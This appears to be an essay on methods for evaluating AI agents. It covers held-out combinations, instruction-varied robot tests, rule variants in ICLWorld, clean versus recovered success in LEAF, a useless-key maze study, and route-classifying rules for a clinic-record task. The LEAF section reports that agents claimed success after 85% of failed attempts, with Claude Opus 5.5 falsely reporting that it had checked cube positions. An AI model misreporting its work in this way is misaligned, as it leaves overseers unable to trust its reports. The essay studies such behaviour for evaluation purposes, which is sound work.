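The drawer test requires a dataset that an evaluator can search, remove examples from and retrain the agent on. Outsiders can rarely do this with a robot that follows written requests or a language model that operates a computer, because the training data are often private or too large to inspect. The goal also becomes an instruction, such as "open the drawer", which does not mention the window, so the evaluator has to decide what else must stay as it was.

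### When "unseen" is a guess

In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) set the same standard for robots that follow instructions as the drawer test does. They write that a claim of compositional generalisation needs evidence that the agent knows the components and that a specified training set does not contain the combination.

Their own benchmark only partly meets this standard. Its 48 simulated scenes reuse objects and skills from RoboTwin 2.0, a public set of robot training tasks, and come without demonstrations. But ten of the 12 robot policies they tested had learned from other robot recordings, or from images, text or video, before they trained on RoboTwin, and nobody can search all of that material for a matching scene. The training history of the other two is unclear.

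An evaluator can use an agent's performance, instead of its training dataset, as evidence that the agent is familiar with the parts of a combination. Li and colleagues ran ten of the policies on the original tasks behind their object-selection scenes. Nine policies completed at least nine of the ten tasks in 70% or more of runs, so missing manipulation skills probably do not explain most of their failures in the new scenes. Performance cannot show that a combination was absent from training, because an agent may succeed on a new combination or fail on one it was trained on. The evaluator has to rely on records of the agent's route and on matched versions of the task that differ in one respect.

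### Changing the instruction but not the scene

Li and colleagues tested whether a robot's choice depends on its instruction by repeating each starting state with a different target. In a scene with three blocks, for example, they asked for the red, the green and the blue block in turn. A policy passed only if the first object it moved by at least 5 centimetres was the right one every time. A policy that ignored the instruction and chose at random among k objects would pass with probability (1/k)ᵏ, which is 25% for two objects and 3.7% for three. The average of this probability over their ten scenes is 16%.

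The ten policies passed on 39 of 1,000 starting states, or 3.9%. They did worse than random choice because they moved the same object under every instruction on 68% of the states. A language-model agent using GPT-6 to control the arm through software tools passed on 44 of 50, so the requests were feasible.

If each scene is tested with only one instruction, the success rate largely reflects whether the object the policies move by default is the target. In one scene, the benchmark's standard request is for the smaller of two blocks, and the 12 policies succeeded in 77% of those runs. When Li and colleagues requested the larger block, ten of the policies moved it first in only 8 of 100 runs.

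The defaults seem to come from the demonstrations. In each of the three training tasks that Li and colleagues examined, the policies usually chose the object that the scripted controller had moved first. Li and colleagues had predicted this for the task with blocks of different sizes before seeing the results. When asked for the largest block, eight policies moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and moved the smallest first in 145. Each training task had one fixed goal, so a policy could learn it without using the instruction to choose between blocks. Retraining on demonstrations with a different order would test this explanation directly, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

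Knowing an agent's training data is not enough to determine what it has learned. Nine of the policies had the same reported RoboTwin training data, but in the three-colour scene, one passed on all ten starting states and five passed on none.

A further experiment covered 315 runs by five policies and two language-model agents. It recorded the first object touched in each run and whether the run succeeded.

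| First object touched | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Requested object | 110 | 50 |
| Another object | 21 | 71 |
| No touch above the force threshold | 35 | 28 |

In 50 runs, the robot touched the right object first but did not finish the task. It finished the task in 21 runs after first touching the wrong object. Most of those first touches were probably bumps rather than detours, because in 15 of the 21 runs the wrong object moved less than 5 centimetres.

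These measures show which object the robot went for, but direct success also depends on how it carried out the task. An arm that locked the window before opening the requested drawer would still have selected the right drawer.

### Three rules for one task

A similar test can vary how the agent must do a task. For *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 160 tasks for computer-using agents and simulated robots. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting situation but a different rule, which the agent receives as text or as a video demonstration. In one task, the agent rewrites notifications to three customers. The first rule requires a lowercase first letter followed by capitals, the second requires the reverse, and the third requires a capital at the start of every word. An agent that always capitalizes the same way can satisfy at most one of these rules.

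OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted all three versions of 37 computer tasks with video demonstrations. It succeeded on 18 tasks under the first rule, 18 under the second and 28 under the third, but on only 14 under all three. Habit alone cannot explain its success on those 14. Succeeding three times is harder than succeeding once, so the lower number does not mean that the other successes came from habit. If the results for the three rules had been independent, the agent would have succeeded under all three on about 7 tasks.

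Liu and colleagues also ran the tasks under the third rule without telling the agent the rule. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 2 of the 37. In one of these runs, it had to merge conflicting records and kept the newer value of each field, which happened to be the rule. A sensible guess can therefore match even a rule that was chosen to be unusual.

A failed run does not show that the agent misunderstood the rule. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra answered a multiple-choice question about the rule correctly in 97.3% of cases but succeeded in only 57.7% of the matching runs. On the robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%.

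Like the original drawer test, these tasks are scored on the final state. An agent that copied the notifications into another program, changed the letters there and pasted them back would pass if the result was right. Using three versions of the rule makes accidental success less likely, but it does not show whether the agent took a detour like this one.

### Clean success and recovery

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded more of what happens during a run. Its 40 simulated robot tasks each contain at least one hidden trap that defeats the usual approach. In one, a card lying flat on a board is too thin for the gripper to pinch, so the robot has to slide it to the edge and grasp the part that sticks out. Each task has three variants, and the agent gets up to three attempts at each.

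A run is a clean success if the agent finishes on the first attempt without any error or correction. Xie and colleagues separately count runs in which the agent repairs an error during the first attempt and runs in which it succeeds on a later attempt. The table gives percentages of the 120 variants.

| Agent | Clean success | Recovered in first attempt | Succeeded on a later attempt | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
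| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 27.5 | 45.8 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 47.5%. But Opus had 18 clean successes to GPT-6 Astra's 8, so which model ranks higher depends on whether successes with repaired errors count.

Clean success is different from direct success, as the drawer shows:

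| Route | Without an error | With a repaired error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Pulls the drawer open | Loses its grip and pulls again |
| Detour | Locks the window, opens the drawer, unlocks the window | Fails to pull the drawer, then takes the detour |

By Xie and colleagues' definition, a smooth detour could be clean, unless the evaluator treated locking the window as an error. One of their tasks requires a similar route. Some butter is on a turntable under a shelf, and the robot has to turn the table to reach it, then turn the table back to its original angle. This resembles locking and unlocking the window, but the task has no direct route.

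An agent allowed several attempts may succeed on a later one by luck. Xie and colleagues therefore compared agents that remembered their failed attempts with agents that did not. On tasks where the scene resets after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 45% of cases. Within three attempts, it succeeded in 62% of cases without memory and 86% with it. An evaluator who gives an agent several chances to find the direct route needs the same comparison before attributing an improvement to learning.

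An agent's account of what it did is a poor substitute for a record of the route it took. On two tasks where failure was hard to see, the agents claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. In one case, Opus reported checking the position of some cubes in a box when two were still lying on the box's transparent lid.

### A useless key in a maze

Route records can also reveal the influence of an object unrelated to the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

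In one set of runs, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always succeeded. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. That success rate alone gives almost no sign that the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, or that 75% of the moves that were not on a shortest route brought it closer to the key.

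Unlike the detour past the window, a trip to the key does not help the agent reach its goal. The experiment also holds out no combination of task and context, so it measures distraction rather than direct success. The 75% figure needs a baseline, because in an open grid up to half of the available moves bring an agent closer to any given square, and walls change that proportion. Running the same maze without the key would show how often the agent moves toward the key's location anyway.

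In a second maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed through a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Both paths were optimal, so collecting the key was not a detour, and the agent might have favoured that side of the maze for another reason. Arghal and colleagues ran the maze without the key as a control. In their main results, they report how much the routes overlapped, but not how often the agent chose the same path when the key was missing. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

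Arghal and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that associations from training compete with the goal in the prompt. For example, text about games often links keys with progress, so the model may move towards a key even when the key is useless.

A simple first test would keep the maze the same but call the object a pebble instead of a key. If the agent stopped going to it, the meaning of "key" would matter. If it still went there, it might go to any marked square. The prompt also explains the symbols for the key and the door, so the agent may be responding to that explanation instead of to anything it learned in training. Removing the explanation would help to separate the two.

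To test the role of training, researchers would have to change the training. Since the weights are public, they could further train one copy of the model on games where keys are useful and another on games where they are useless, keeping everything else the same. If the first copy then collected more useless keys in the maze than the second, this would show that such associations can cause the behaviour, but it would not prove that they did so in the original model.

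### Editing a record in an unfamiliar program

Suppose a clinic keeps its patient records in a program built only for that clinic. To change a field, the user drags it into a side panel, types the new value and confirms twice. The program can also export all the records as a spreadsheet and import them again. The clinic asks a software agent to change one patient's phone number. The agent exports the records, edits the number in an ordinary spreadsheet program and imports the file, so the clinic's program now has the correct number.

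The task is to change the number, and the context is the clinic's program. The agent has moved the task into a more familiar context and brought the result back. However, exporting a file leaves the program's records as they were, so an event rule that only looked for earlier changes to those records would miss the detour. The rule has to identify the step that entered the new number:

```
if the number is wrong, or the run changed anything else in the records:
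    return "failure"
edit = the last step that changed this phone number
if edit used the side panel:
    return "direct"
if edit was an import of a file changed in another program:
    return "detour"
return "other"
```

This rule still labels a run as direct if the agent opens a spreadsheet only to look up the number and then uses the panel to change it. If the agent imports the edited file and then saves the same number in the panel, the run is a detour, because the import was the last step that changed the number. "Other" covers routes such as writing to the database with a command.

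Checking the first line of the rule requires the program's log as well as the final records. If a receptionist updates another patient's address after the export, the import may restore the old one. Comparing the records from before and after the run would then show no change to that address, although the agent has undone the receptionist's update.

Next, the evaluator runs matched versions of the task. These results are invented, with 100 runs of each version:

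| Version | Direct | Detour | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side panel, export available | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Ordinary edit form, export available | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Side panel, export disabled | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Side panel, export available, instruction says to use the panel | 80 | 5 | 15 |

The agent can use the panel in most runs, but it usually exports the records when it has a choice. It rarely exports them when the program has an ordinary form, so a general habit of using spreadsheets doesn't fully explain the detours. In the last row, the evaluator asks for the direct route, a control that wasn't possible with the robot arm in the drawer test. Xie and colleagues similarly told agents the hidden cause of a failure. This raised Opus's success rate on retrying a set of tasks it had failed from 43% to 93%, so it could usually carry out the repair once it knew the problem.

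All these conclusions hold whatever the training data contained, because they come from comparing the same agent in different versions of the task. They do not show that the agent generalised to an unseen combination, because its developer may have trained it on a program with the same kind of panel. The evaluator should therefore report that the agent used the panel in 20% of runs, without calling this a direct success rate for a held-out pairing.

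Building a new program makes prior exposure less likely. Liu and colleagues built all 30 of their environments themselves for this reason, but they have since published them, so later models may train on them. An evaluator could reduce the chance of exposure further by generating the panel's layout and steps at random and keeping them private. But then the panel would be unfamiliar, so the pairing would not count as an unseen combination.

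One way around this is to put the examples in the prompt. The evaluator could show the agent how to change an address in the side panel and a phone number in an ordinary form, but never a phone number in the panel. The prompt is then a small dataset that the evaluator can search in full. The agent may still know similar panels from training, so the evaluator should repeat the test without the examples. If the agent uses the panel successfully in 75% of runs with the examples and 70% without them, it probably already knew most of what it needed. If the rate without them is 10%, the examples account for most of its success, and the agent has applied them to a pairing they did not include.
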